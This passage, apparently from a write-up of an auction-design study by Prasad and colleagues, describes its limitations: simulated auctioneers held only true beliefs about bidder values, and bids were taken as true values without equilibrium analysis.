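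In the simulations, the auctioneer's beliefs were always true. If it wrongly believed that winner 2's value was at least 17 when it was 12, it would set a price that winner 2 would refuse, and the item could go to somebody who values it less. Prasad and colleagues regard realistic models of what auctioneers know as the most pressing next step. They also treated the bids as true values and did not work out how bidders would behave in equilibrium when the weakest-type prices are outside the core.
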